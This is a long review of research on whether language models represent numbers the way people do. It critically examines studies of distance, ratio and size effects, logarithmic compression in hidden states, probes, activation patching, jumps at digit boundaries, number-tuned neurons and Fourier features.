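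A fourth candidate is the number of tokens that some recent models use to write out their reasoning before they answer. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that models used more tokens on problems that took people longer, after controlling for problem length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no such general correspondence for made-up words. Even a good match would not show that people and models reason in the same way, as *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) acknowledges.

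### Six small models and the numbers 1 to 9

In the best-known test, Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) took language models' hidden states for the numbers 1 to 9, written as digits or as words, and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair. Their paper, *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, covers BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, GPT-2, T5 and BART in versions with 110 to 140 million parameters, which are very small by current standards.

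For the distance effect, the researchers averaged the similarities of all number pairs the same distance apart and fitted a straight line to the averages. For the size effect, they grouped the pairs by their smaller number instead. For the ratio effect, they fitted a falling exponential curve. They scored each fit by its R², the share of the variation that the line or curve accounts for. The average R² across models, layers and formats was 0.95 for distance, 0.65 for size and 0.79 for ratio.

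Shah and colleagues used these results to argue that there is less need to assume the brain has built-in circuitry for the mental number line. They reasoned that if a model can acquire something like the line from text, the line must be latent in the statistics of language. They did not suggest that the models process numbers as people do.

The size effect was strong only for digits, with an average R² of 0.84, compared with 0.60 for lower-case number words and 0.52 for capitalised ones. A model that converted "four" and "4" into the same magnitude should have shown the effect equally for both. Larger versions of the six models did no better, with average R² values of 0.93 for distance, 0.60 for size and 0.73 for ratio.

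The high score for distance is partly due to averaging, which reduces the 36 pairs of numbers from 1 to 9 to eight points, one for each distance. The point for distance 1 combines eight pairs (1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9), while the point for distance 8 is just the pair 1 and 9. A model could represent 2 and 3 as very different and 7 and 8 as almost identical, and the average might still fall on the line. There are signs of such irregularities. When Shah and colleagues used the similarities to arrange the numbers along a single line, 2 and 9 were the furthest from their positions on a logarithmic number line. The correlation with the logarithmic positions averaged only 0.56.

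### What two perfect number lines would score

A more serious problem is that these scores barely distinguish a compressed line from an evenly spaced one. Suppose a model had a perfect number line, and the similarity of two numbers fell in direct proportion to their distance along it. The same scoring method would then give these R² values, with all 36 pairs counted separately for the ratio effect:

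| Effect | Evenly spaced line | Logarithmic line | Average of the six models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Size | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Ratio | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

Testing for the distance effect can't distinguish a linear number line from a logarithmic one, because averaging makes the logarithmic curve almost straight. Any representation that keeps the numbers roughly in order will do well on this test.

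The score for the size effect is even misleading, because the evenly spaced line does better than the logarithmic one. If the smaller number in a pair is 1, the larger one can be anything from 2 to 9, so these pairs are 4.5 apart on average. If the smaller number is 8, the only possible pair is 8 and 9, which are 1 apart. In general, pairs with the smaller number *m* have an average distance of

(10 − *m*) / 2

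This falls linearly as *m* grows, so similarity rises linearly. An evenly spaced code therefore gets a perfect score for the size effect, even though 1 and 2 are as far apart in it as 8 and 9.

A proper test would keep the distance fixed, as experiments on people do. For example, it could use only the eight pairs of neighbours and check whether the two numbers in each pair become more similar from 1 and 2 up to 8 and 9. Neighbours would stay equally far apart on an evenly spaced line, but on a logarithmic line the distance between them would shrink from 0.69 to 0.12.

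The ratio effect better distinguishes a logarithmic line from an evenly spaced one, and the six models' average of 0.79 is closer to the score of an evenly spaced line. But random irregularities would also lower a logarithmic line's score, so the average doesn't show that the models' lines were evenly spaced. The 2023 results do support the conclusion that all six models placed the numbers 1 to 9 roughly in order of magnitude.

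Even a clear sign of compression could have more than one explanation. For the numbers 1 to 9, a compressed number line and the rival account based on frequency and associations predict nearly the same response times. Krajcsi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.89 between the two predictions, which is negative only because their scales run in opposite directions.

### From BERT to Qwen2.5-Math

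In February 2026, Hu and colleagues repeated the similarity test with BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematical text. They put the numbers in sentences such as "I have a total of 3 apples", instead of presenting them alone as Shah and colleagues had, to see whether the effects still appear when the task changes.

The distance and ratio effects appeared in both BERT and Qwen2.5-Math. Numbers that were further apart had less similar states, which matches the finding that people compare numbers faster when they are further apart. The fits were nearly perfect across sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic and order. Hu and colleagues left sentences about odd, even and prime numbers out of this analysis because the states for those sentences had a different structure.

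The size effect was less consistent. BERT showed it in all these tasks. Qwen2.5-Math showed it in sentences where the number was greater than another or came directly after it, but not where the number was smaller or came directly before. Hu and colleagues conclude that the maths model prioritizes the logic of the task over general magnitude.

That may be right, but the pairs were also grouped by their smaller number, so a weaker "size effect" here does not mean a less compressed line. The sentences might also be part of the cause. In "A number bigger than two is three", attention can bring information about "two" into the hidden state for "three". In the opposite task, the neighbouring number is on the other side.

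Hu and colleagues also examined how Qwen2.5-Math encodes parity. They found one direction in the hidden states that tracks magnitude and another that runs from the average hidden state for odd numbers to the average for even numbers. The angle between them was 88.8°, nearly a right angle. If the two directions are at right angles, the model can change what it encodes about parity without changing what it encodes about magnitude. The direction separating prime from composite numbers was only 68.8° from the magnitude direction.

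The choice of numbers may explain much of this difference. The odd numbers from 1 to 9 average 5, and so do the even ones, so no difference in average magnitude affects the parity direction. The primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 average 4.25, while the composites 4, 6, 8 and 9 average 6.75, so a direction from primes to composites also points partly towards larger numbers. The result does show that the maths model encodes parity alongside magnitude, as people do, but the near-right angle is weaker evidence of a special separation than it seems.

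### Confidence in GPT-3

Shaki and colleagues tested the GPT-3 model text-davinci-003 by measuring its confidence, which they calculated as the correct answer's share of the combined probability of "yes" and "no". When they asked directly which of two numbers was larger, the model's confidence was too high for any effect to appear. So they instead stated that x is one number and y is another, then asked whether x is less (or greater) than y. They used the words "one" to "nine" and asked about each pair in 120 variations.

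GPT-3 was more confident when comparing numbers that were further apart. The same was true for hundreds ("one hundred" and up) and for the sizes of animals. Shaki and colleagues attribute this to "some kind of a 'mental number line'". They argue that frequency in the training text doesn't easily explain the effect, because people probably compare neighbouring numbers more often than distant ones.

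In people, the distance effect is not limited to comparisons of size. But GPT-3 did not show it when comparing the positions of letters in the alphabet, and showed the reverse effect when comparing months. The reversal may occur because months form a cycle, so September comes before January as well as after it.

Shaki and colleagues also tested for the SNARC effect by having GPT-3 answer with the words "left" and "right". When the task was to say whether a number was smaller or larger than five, GPT-3 was more confident if small numbers went with "left" (0.91) than under the opposite rule (0.74). When the task was to classify numbers as odd or even, it was less confident if small numbers went with "left" (0.68) than under the opposite rule (0.82). People often show the SNARC effect even in the parity task, although Shaki and colleagues note that in some experiments it appeared only when magnitude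 was relevant.

### Any familiar order can produce a distance effect

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, showed that the distance effect has little to do with numbers in particular. They had 40 people learn the order of seven items through feedback on one pair at a time. People were then more accurate the further apart two items were in the order. In a second test, people saw new items with statements about which of two neighbours ranked higher, and had to work out the rest of the order. In this test, they were less accurate and slower the further apart the items were.

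Russin and colleagues attribute the difference to two strategies. If people already know the order, they can compare two positions in one step, and they are less likely to confuse positions that are far apart. If they have to reason from one statement to the next, a greater distance requires more steps, which gives them more chances to make a mistake.

Language models showed the same contrast. Russin and colleagues asked them about familiar orders, such as countries by population, and new ones, such as the heights of people just described to them. Of 18 models, 15 were more accurate when items were farther apart in the familiar orders, but less accurate when items were farther apart in the new ones. When the models could write out their reasoning, 18 of 19 used more tokens for items that were farther apart in the new orders.

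This is a closer match between people and models than any of the similarity scores, because both did the same tasks and the effect reversed under the same conditions. But it is evidence about ordered knowledge in general, because a distance effect shows that a model has learned an order, and other things, such as countries, can be ordered as well as numbers.

### Making the model choose

Tests have not yet settled whether a model's choices depend on ratio. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested this in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* with questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?". They mixed scientific and decimal notation because the models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation.

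Yuchi and colleagues trained probes on seven open models with seven or eight billion parameters. One type of probe estimated the logarithm of each number from its hidden state, and they took the number with the higher estimate as the model's choice. This worked well for numbers far apart, but accuracy fell once the larger number was less than twice the smaller. When the numbers were within about 15 percent of each other, the probe did no better than guessing.

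This resembles the human ratio effect and could arise as it would on a noisy logarithmic line, where the readings of two close numbers overlap. But here the noise may come from the probe. A second type of probe used the hidden state at the end of the question to predict directly which number was larger. It was right 93 to 99 percent of the time, and in four of the seven models it was much more accurate on close numbers than the first probe. The hidden states of those four models evidently contained a more precise comparison than the first probe could recover.

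The models' own answers were much worse, only 50 to 70 percent accurate. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number. The prompt included one worked example, with the correct answer first in some versions and second in others, and Llama-2 chose whichever position had been correct in the example. For such a model, accuracy measures how it copies examples, and a missing ratio effect is not evidence of how the model represents numbers.

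GPT-4.1 did far better, at 94 percent, and erred most often on close numbers. Five examples also helped the smaller models, but they still performed at chance when the two numbers were within about 7 percent of each other. So better models' answers show a ratio effect, at least with mixed notation. People may well find such questions harder for close numbers too, but they would also have to convert one notation into the other, which Moyer and Landauer did not time.

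### A ratio effect without a number line

The decline in accuracy for close numbers does not have to come from a noisy line. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?". They measured how close each pair was by its margin:

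margin = log *r*₁ − log *r*₂ + log *s*₁ − log *s*₂

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two numerals, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the sizes of their units in metres. Using base-10 logarithms, the margin for 110 cm and 1.2 m is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0, or about −0.04. The margin is negative because the second length is greater, and close to zero because the lengths are nearly equal.

All seven models showed a ratio effect. They were accurate when the margin (the logarithm of the ratio between the two quantities) was large and made more errors as it approached zero.

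Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer over the other. They focused on close pairs, in which the larger quantity was less than about 1.6 times the smaller. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, the true margin between the two quantities accounted for only 2 percent of the variation in preference, while two crude cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, accounted for 76 percent.

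A model that compares lengths using the numeral and the unit as separate cues can show a ratio effect without placing the lengths on a common scale. When two lengths with different units are nearly equal, the one with the larger numeral must have the smaller unit, so the cues conflict. When the lengths are very different, the cues more often agree or one clearly dominates. The model would therefore make most of its errors on close pairs.

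Sasaki and colleagues also edited the models' hidden states, replacing the parts that tracked the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units with the same parts from other questions. The answers changed as predicted more often than when they replaced the parts that tracked the two converted lengths. This is evidence that the cues affect the answers and don't just summarize them statistically, although Sasaki and colleagues caution that they have not identified the exact mechanism. Their main tests also required short answers, whereas Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which reasons before it answers, often converted the units explicitly.

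### What the numbers 1 to 9 cannot show

Digits can act as conflicting cues, just as numerals and units can. When people compare 47 and 62, for example, the larger number has the smaller ones digit. The single digits in the tests by Shah and colleagues and Hu and colleagues could not reveal this compatibility effect or the jumps in response time that people have at decade boundaries, such as between 59 and 60. According to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), researchers have paid little attention to whether models show such place-value effects.

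Place value can also imitate a ratio effect. For example, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained another model only on artificial sequences, with no human language. They then gave it example pairs of three-digit numerals with the larger one named, and tested it on new pairs. After 8,192 examples, it was right 97 percent of the time when the smaller number was half the larger, but only 68 percent when the ratio was 14 to 15.

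Comparing only the first digits, and guessing when they are equal, would give similar results. If one number is twice the other, their first digits always differ, so this method would always be right. At a ratio of 14 to 15, the first digits differ for just over a third of pairs, if the smaller numbers are spread evenly over the possible range. Guessing on the rest would give an overall accuracy of about 68 percent. The network may not work this way, but we can't rule it out from the accuracy figures.

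The result also weakens the link between these effects and language. Shah and colleagues suggested that the number line might be latent in text, but this network had not learned from any text before it saw the examples. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (2025) also reports distance and ratio effects in image-recognition networks. Language may be enough to produce the effects, but they can arise without it.

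A better behavioural test would use two-digit numbers and vary distance, ratio and digit conflict separately. The pairs 42 and 57, and 47 and 62, are a start. Both are 15 apart, though their ratios differ slightly (1.36 and 1.32). A model that compared only overall magnitudes should be a little less confident about the second pair. If its confidence fell by much more than the ratio predicts, it would show the compatibility effect found in humans, which would suggest that it compares digits separately.

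## Measuring whether models space numbers logarithmically

Comparison tests don't establish how a model spaces its numbers, so researchers have also tried to measure the spacing. On an evenly spaced line, 10 is as far from 20 as 90 is from 100. On a logarithmic line, the first distance is 0.69 and the second is only 0.11, using natural logarithms.

A hidden state is not itself a position on a line, and researchers have dealt with this in three ways.

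Researchers can project a model's internal states for different numbers onto one dimension, which gives each number a position, and then compare the gaps between positions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds this dimension without using the numbers' values. Partial least squares (PLS) finds the dimension that varies most closely with a target, such as the value of each number, so the target can influence the spacing.

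Researchers can train a linear probe to predict either a number or its logarithm from a model's hidden state. But if one value in the hidden state is *n* and another is ln *n*, both probes will succeed perfectly, and neither result will show how the state as a whole spaces the numbers.

Or they can measure the distance between every pair of hidden states and check which of two formulas fits better:

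evenly spaced: *d*(*m*, *n*) = *a* + *b* |*m* − *n*|

logarithmic: *d*(*m*, *n*) = *a* + *b* |ln *m* − ln *n*|

This uses the whole hidden state. But the distances also reflect everything else that differs between two numbers, including how many digits they have.

### Numbers near powers of ten

The best-known claim that models have a compressed number line comes from the projection method. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) tested six models with the numbers 1 to 20 and with groups of 40 numbers around larger powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. Each prompt gave three examples of a number equal to itself, then a new number and an equals sign. The researchers took the hidden state at the final equals sign and kept only the numbers that the model then copied correctly.

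They projected the states onto one dimension, averaged the positions within each group, and fitted a formula to the steps from one group to the next:

step *i* = α β^*i*

The scaling index β describes how fast the steps between neighboring groups of numbers grow. If the groups around 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 sit at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, the steps are equal, β is 1, and the spacing is logarithmic. On an evenly spaced line, the steps would be 90, 900 and 9,000, so β would be 10. A β below 1 means the line is more compressed than a logarithmic one.

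The table shows the results for the layer where each projection fitted best. The last two columns give rank correlations, which are 1 if the positions are in the right order.

| Model | β with PCA | β with PLS | Order of numbers, PCA | Order of letter strings, PCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
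| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.33 | 1.93 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

With PCA, all six models look roughly logarithmic or more compressed. With PLS, every β is higher, and Mistral-7B goes from almost exactly logarithmic to beyond evenly spaced, though that estimate is very uncertain (standard deviation 8.28). AlQuabeh and colleagues trust PCA more because PLS is fitted to the numbers' values and stretches the line to match them. That is a good reason to doubt the PLS figures, but the PCA dimension accounts for only 31 to 60 percent of the variation between states, so it doesn't give the spacing of the whole representation either. In Llama-3.1-8B the numbers are not even in order along that dimension, so the model's β of 1.14 means little.

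The choice of numbers causes a bigger problem, because near powers of ten a number's logarithm is almost equivalent to its digit count. The numbers from 1 to 20 have 1.55 digits on average, those from 81 to 120 have 2.53, and those from 981 to 1,020 have 3.53. A model that encoded only the digit count would therefore space the groups almost equally and get a β of about 1. If the groups went up to 10,000, it would also get a rank correlation of about 0.97, as high as the best model in the table.

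Because longer numbers take up more tokens, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the test with strings of random letters of matching lengths. If a model's states track magnitude and not length, these strings should not line up. They didn't in GPT-2 Large, but in Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B they were almost as well ordered as the numbers. With PLS, the rank correlation for letters was above 0.8 in all six models. The main dimension accounted for less of the variation with letters (16 to 24 percent) than with numbers, so numbers probably have some extra structure. For at least two of the models, though, length could explain most of the apparent number line.

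Testing numbers with the same number of digits would avoid the confound. For example, 100, 300 and 900 all have three digits, but 300 is halfway between the other two on a logarithmic line and only a quarter of the way along an even one. AlQuabeh and colleagues also tested four-digit numbers, by asking models for celebrities' birth years, and found strong compression in Llama-3.1-8B, with a β of 0.50. But birth years cover too narrow a range to distinguish logarithmic from even spacing. A logarithmic line from 1900 to 2000 would put 1950 at 50.6 percent of the way along, rather than 50 percent, so logarithmic spacing cannot explain the compression in these states.

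A later study suggests that β is still related to what models can do. In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues measured β with PCA in nine base models (models without further training to follow instructions). The models with more compressed lines, which look more human, were worse at comparing numbers. This is only a correlation, and better training may explain both the less compressed lines and the better performance.

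### What a linear probe recovers

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) does not contradict the findings of logarithmic spacing, though its title misleadingly suggests that it does. "Linearly" describes the type of probe. Zhu and colleagues trained their probes to predict log₂ *x*, not *x*, because the numbers ranged from two digits to ten. The probes' success is therefore no evidence for even spacing, although AlQuabeh and colleagues and Cacioli both cite the paper for the view that numbers are evenly spaced.

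As Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B answered addition questions, the probes' predictions correlated very strongly with the true logarithms at every layer. However, strong correlations are easy to get over such a wide range of numbers. When numbers of each length are equally common, as in this experiment, the digit count alone accounts for about 99 percent of the variation in the logarithm. The probes did less well on a stricter measure. At every layer, fewer than half of their predictions were within 1 percent of the true number.

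Zhu and colleagues checked that the states contain more than a number's length. They trained other probes to predict a random number with as many digits as the real one, and these did worse. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, numbers of the same length got nearly the same prediction, but by layer 10 the predictions were close to the true values. The model seems to start from the length of a number and then refine its estimate of the magnitude.

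The model may not use this estimate when it adds. Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the sum 5678 + 1234 and replaced the hidden state at the 6 with the state at the same position in 9999. From a state at that position, a probe can read the number formed by the digits so far, which is 56 in the original and 99 in the replacement. The answer changed from 6912 to 7212, as if only the 6 had become a 9. The addition therefore used the digit from that position, not the magnitude that the probe could read.

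The magnitude of the answer seems to matter more. When Zhu and colleagues pushed the states at the end of the question in layers 14 to 19 towards a larger predicted result, Mistral-7B gave a larger answer 73 percent of the time. They counted any larger number as a success, such as 12515 instead of 6455 for 2936 + 3519, so this is evidence of only a rough influence on size.

Probes can also find different directions for the same magnitude. Yuchi and colleagues, whose probes also predicted logarithms, trained one on both decimals and scientific notation, and it recovered numbers in Mistral-7B with a typical error of 2.3 percent. But a probe trained only on decimals did much worse on scientific notation, with an R² of 0.56, and one trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. On real scientific papers, the typical error rose to 19 percent. A probe's accuracy in one setting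 may therefore depend partly on the format of the prompts.

This freedom helps explain why probes and projections can disagree. In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously (Student Abstract)*, Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) found that linear models could reconstruct numbers from embeddings with an R² of at least 0.95, but principal components accounted for less than 40 percent of the variation. A probe can recover a number accurately from a small part of the embedding, even if most of the embedding varies for other reasons.

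### Fitting every distance

Cacioli avoided both problems by comparing whole hidden states. Cacioli also registered the hypotheses, analyses and success criteria before collecting the data, which is unusual in this field and makes it harder to pick a favourable layer or measure afterwards. The main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The registered plan also included an exploratory comparison with the base version of Llama, and Cacioli later added Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

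The test used 26 numbers: 1 to 10, 15, the tens from 20 to 100, and then 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. Cacioli put each number into five sentences, averaged its hidden states over them, and measured the distances between all 325 pairs. Cacioli then compared how well these distances fit even spacing, logarithmic spacing, and a power law that places a number *n* at *n*^*p*. With *p* = 1 the power law gives even spacing, and as *p* approaches 0 the spacing becomes practically logarithmic.

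In both main models, the logarithmic line fit the distances better than the even one at all 16 layers that Cacioli had chosen in advance, which make up the second half of each model. This held for both straight-line distances and distances based on cosine similarity. At the best layers of Llama, the logarithmic line accounted for 83 to 88 percent of the variation in distance, compared with 14 to 32 percent for the even line. The best value of *p* was about 0.01. The logarithmic line also fit better at all 14 of Qwen's chosen layers, but it accounted for less of the variation, mostly no more than 54 percent.

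Because each layer adds to the running total from the one before, the 16 results are not independent. The consistency across three model families is stronger evidence. The scores also don't rule out the many other smooth curves that flatten much as a logarithm does. Cacioli acknowledges this and claims only that the distances are compressed like a logarithm, not that the model stores one.

The choice of numbers was much better suited to separating magnitude from length, because several numbers had the same digit count. Log magnitude on its own explained 55 to 63 percent of the variation in distance, and digit count on its own explained 8 to 15 percent. Tokenization does not explain the result either. Llama reads nearly all of these numbers as single tokens and Mistral reads them digit by digit, but both showed the logarithmic pattern. (Every number above 15 ended in zero, however, so the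 test could easily miss patterns that repeat every ten.)

This is the strongest evidence so far that language models compress large numbers. It applies to whole numbers up to 1,000 in models with seven or eight billion parameters, particularly in their later layers. *Do Large Language Models Perceive Orderly Number Concepts as Humans?* introduces a different metric, called orderliness, for how number embeddings are arranged in space. This metric shows a different pattern across layers, starting high in the early layers and then falling in two phases. In Llama 3.1, the decline is closely linked to the model taking in context and preparing its next token. A claim that a model "has" a number line should therefore specify both the layer and the measure.

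### A Weber fraction in the human range

Cacioli also tested whether the compressed spacing appears in the models' choices. The models compared quantities written in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", because plain digits were too easy. Llama got 78.5 percent right, and its accuracy depended on the ratio between the two numbers. Its Weber fraction was 0.20, within the range of 0.10 to 0.25 that Cacioli gives for people, though the 95 percent interval was 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's Weber fraction was 0.53, and its accuracy depended more on the difference between the numbers than on their ratio. Qwen's was 0.18, but the interval (0.04 to 1.53) is too wide for the estimate to mean much.

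Llama matches people less closely than its Weber fraction of 0.20 suggests. On a noisy logarithmic line, that fraction predicts about 57 percent correct when one number is 5 percent larger than the other, and almost no errors when it is three times as large. Llama did better than predicted on the close pairs, with 75 percent correct, and worse on the distant ones, with 89 percent. Its errors on pairs as different as 10 and 30 probably come from the wording of the quantities or the format of the question, not from overlapping magnitudes.

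Mistral's result has a similar problem. In a control test with plain digits, it scored exactly 50 percent because it kept choosing the same position. Cacioli concludes that the model could not use its number code for comparisons. But Cacioli's later study, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, reports that the same model compared digits with at least 99.9 percent accuracy. The model can do the task, so its 50 percent score, and perhaps its Weber fraction, depends on how the question was asked.

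Cacioli ran the same tests on durations and lengths. Both models spaced these logarithmically too, but compared them no better than chance. They may have failed because of the units and not the magnitudes, as in the comparisons of metres and centimetres that Sasaki and colleagues studied. The quantities came in mixed units, such as "1 year" and "200 days", so the models also had to convert them. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit if the same quantity had dissimilar hidden states in two different units. It did, but Cacioli did not run the single-unit version, so it remains unclear whether the models have a number line that they can't use.

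### Spacing without the matching noise

People's discrimination depends on noise as well as on spacing. Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, looked for something like noise in the states of the two Llama models and Mistral, using the same 26 numbers. A model has the same hidden state every time it reads the same sentence, so Cacioli measured how far each number's states spread across the five sentences, and fitted a power of the number to the spread:

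spread ∝ *n*^*k*

If the spread grew in proportion to the number, *k* would be 1. Instead it was slightly negative, between −0.03 and −0.05, at every layer tested. Cacioli concludes that the models space numbers as biological number codes do, but that their noise changes with the size of the number in the opposite direction.

That conclusion combines two accounts of human discrimination that are alternatives to each other. Noise needs to grow in proportion to the number only if the line is evenly spaced. A model with logarithmic spacing would need a *k* of 0, not 1, and the overall spread gives a *k* close to 0.

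Along the dimension that best tracks magnitude, *k* was −0.19 in the instruction-trained Llama and −0.21 in Mistral. At −0.19, the spread for 1,000 would be about a quarter of the spread for 1. If this spread limited what the model could tell apart, large numbers would be easier to distinguish than small ones at the same ratio. That would still conflict with Weber's law, which predicts equal difficulty at equal ratios. But the estimate is rough because it comes from five sentences, and the spread may have little to do with errors. The spread correlated strongly (about 0.84) with how often each number appears in text, perhaps because common numbers occur in more varied contexts.

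### Where patching has an effect

To find out whether the models use the logarithmic pattern, Cacioli shifted hidden states along the direction of magnitude and measured how much the model's preference between two quantities changed. As a control, Cacioli also shifted the states in random directions. The ratio of the two effects shows how specific the effect is to magnitude:

| Model | Earlier layer | Layer where the logarithmic pattern is strongest |
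| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4.07 (layer 5) | 1.22 (layer 23) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2.85 (layer 13) | 2.29 (layer 22) |

In Llama, magnitude had a specific effect in an early layer, but hardly any where the number line looked best. The contrast is much less clear in Mistral. The effects were also small, and at layer 5 the average shift in Llama's preference was only 2.8 percentage points. (The ratios are safer than the absolute effects, because the paper gives two different values for layer 23.)

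A plot of the neatest layer may therefore show a number line that no longer affects the comparison, possibly because the model has already passed on the information needed for the comparison by that layer. In Zhu and colleagues' patching experiments on Mistral-7B, changing the states of the numbers had a large effect before layer 14 and almost none after layer 20, when only the last token of the question mattered.

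The direction is also uncertain. Cacioli found it with a probe that had 4,096 values per state but only 26 numbers to train on, so it fit perfectly at every layer. The main dimension of variation pointed in a similar direction, but other directions might have given different results. Late layers could also use magnitude in a way that a shift along one straight line doesn't disturb. The experiment therefore shows some use of magnitude in early layers but doesn't rule out a use for the late pattern.

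### Jumps at 10 and 100

A smooth logarithmic line has no special places, but the number of digits changes abruptly between 9 and 10, and between 99 and 100. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* tests whether models' codes jump there too. It covers six models from five families, and compares a plain logarithmic line with one that adds a fixed extra distance whenever two numbers lie on different sides of the boundary:

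*d*(*m*, *n*) = |ln *m* − ln *n*| + 1 if the digit counts differ

In all six models, the version with the jump fitted better at every layer Cacioli had chosen for the main analysis, but not in early and late layers. The boundary at 10 accounted for between 5 percent (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) and 27 percent (Phi-3.5-mini) of the variation in distance, on top of what the logarithm explained. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as large as the average step between other neighbours. An imaginary boundary at 15 had no such effect, and one at 150 had very little.

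The jump at 100 was much larger. Among the numbers from 70 to 130, the distances predicted by a purely logarithmic line had a rank correlation with the actual distances of at most 0.44 in any model, and only 0.14 in Mistral. A logarithm describes the models' spacing of numbers well over three orders of magnitude, but over a short range that crosses 100, the number of digits can matter more. Whether a study finds a smooth line therefore depends partly on how wide a range of numbers it tests.

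Tokenization alone doesn't explain the jump, because Llama encodes both 9 and 10 as single tokens and its states still jump between them. The jump also doesn't seem to depend on a model being able to classify numbers by digit count. When asked whether a number had one digit or two, Gemma switched its answer exactly at 10 and Qwen slightly later, while the other models gave no clear boundary. In five of the six models, confidence also reflected the jump, and was higher for comparisons across the boundary than for comparisons between numbers on the same side that were equally far apart on a logarithmic scale.

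This resembles the human decade effects but has not been shown to be the same effect. The human jump between 59 and 60 occurs without a change in the number of digits. The boundaries at 10 and 100 change both the leading digit and the number of digits, so they cannot show whether models treat every new decade as special.

### Bell curves or slopes

Compression can also be tested in single neurons. Brains have some neurons that respond most to one number and others whose activity rises or falls steadily as numbers increase. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for both kinds in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded the values inside each MLP, which they treat as neurons, while the models read "The number is *n*" with *n* from 1 to 40.

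Every model had neurons whose activity closely tracked the number, but the shape of the top neurons' responses depended on how Wu and colleagues ranked them. When they ranked neurons by how well a straight line fitted their activity, all the top ones rose or fell steadily. This was inevitable, because a neuron that peaks at 18 and falls off on both sides fits a straight line badly. When they ranked by the fit of a quadratic curve, which can bend, some of the top 30 neurons were bell-shaped in 11 of the 17 models. The share reached 43 percent in Llama-3.1-70B and 40 percent in Mistral-Small-24B, but was zero in most of the Qwen models. Further down the ranking, all 17 models had bell-shaped neurons.

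Some of these neurons seem to respond to magnitude and not just to particular digits. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the activity of bell-shaped neurons was fairly similar for "17" and "seventeen", with average correlations across formats of 0.59 to 0.70. Random neurons had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51, so the bell-shaped neurons' advantage was modest in some models.

However, the count of bell-shaped neurons may be too high, because it could include neurons whose activity keeps rising with *n* but by smaller and smaller amounts. Wu and colleagues called a neuron bell-shaped if the quadratic curve explained at least 15 percentage points more of its activity than a straight line did, and peaked between 5 and 36. For a neuron that followed ln *n* exactly, the quadratic curve would explain 12 points more and peak at 34, so the neuron would narrowly fail the test. A neuron that levelled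 off a little sooner, following 1 − e^(−*n*/10), would pass with a gain of about 17 points.

Even if the curves were truly bell-shaped, that would not show whether the model spaces numbers logarithmically. To argue for compression as neuroscientists did for monkeys, researchers would have to measure how the width of each curve grows with its preferred number, over a much larger range than 1 to 40.

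## Testing for periodic codes: Fourier features and digit circles

On any number line, evenly spaced or compressed, 47 is closer to 48 than to 57, but a code that repeats every ten numbers can put 47 and 57 in the same place. Researchers can easily miss such a code if they fit a smooth line to a model's states, so they look for it with Fourier analysis.

Researchers usually put a model's codes for the numbers 0 to 999 in numerical order and calculate their Fourier spectrum, as in the earlier example with the numbers 0 to 7. They then look for peaks, especially at periods of 2, 5 and 10. A peak is a period with much more power than its neighbours.

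A code that depended only on a number's last digit could have power at periods of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2, because only these waves fit a whole number of times into ten numbers. The peak that researchers often find at 2.5 does not represent a separate property, because a code for the remainder after division by 5 contains waves with periods of both 5 and 2.5.

Most of these studies use input embeddings, which are the same in every sentence but are only the model's starting point.

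### Peaks in pretrained models

Zhou and colleagues were the first to find such peaks in the number embeddings of pretrained language models, although *Successor Heads* (2023) had already reported features that follow a number's last digit. They mainly studied GPT-2-XL, which has a single token for each number up to 520, and fine-tuned it on addition. Its embeddings had peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and those of other pretrained models looked similar. A copy of GPT-2-XL trained on addition without any pretraining had no peaks. It got 94.4 percent of sums right, compared with 99.7 percent for the pretrained model, and its wrong answers were often off by one.

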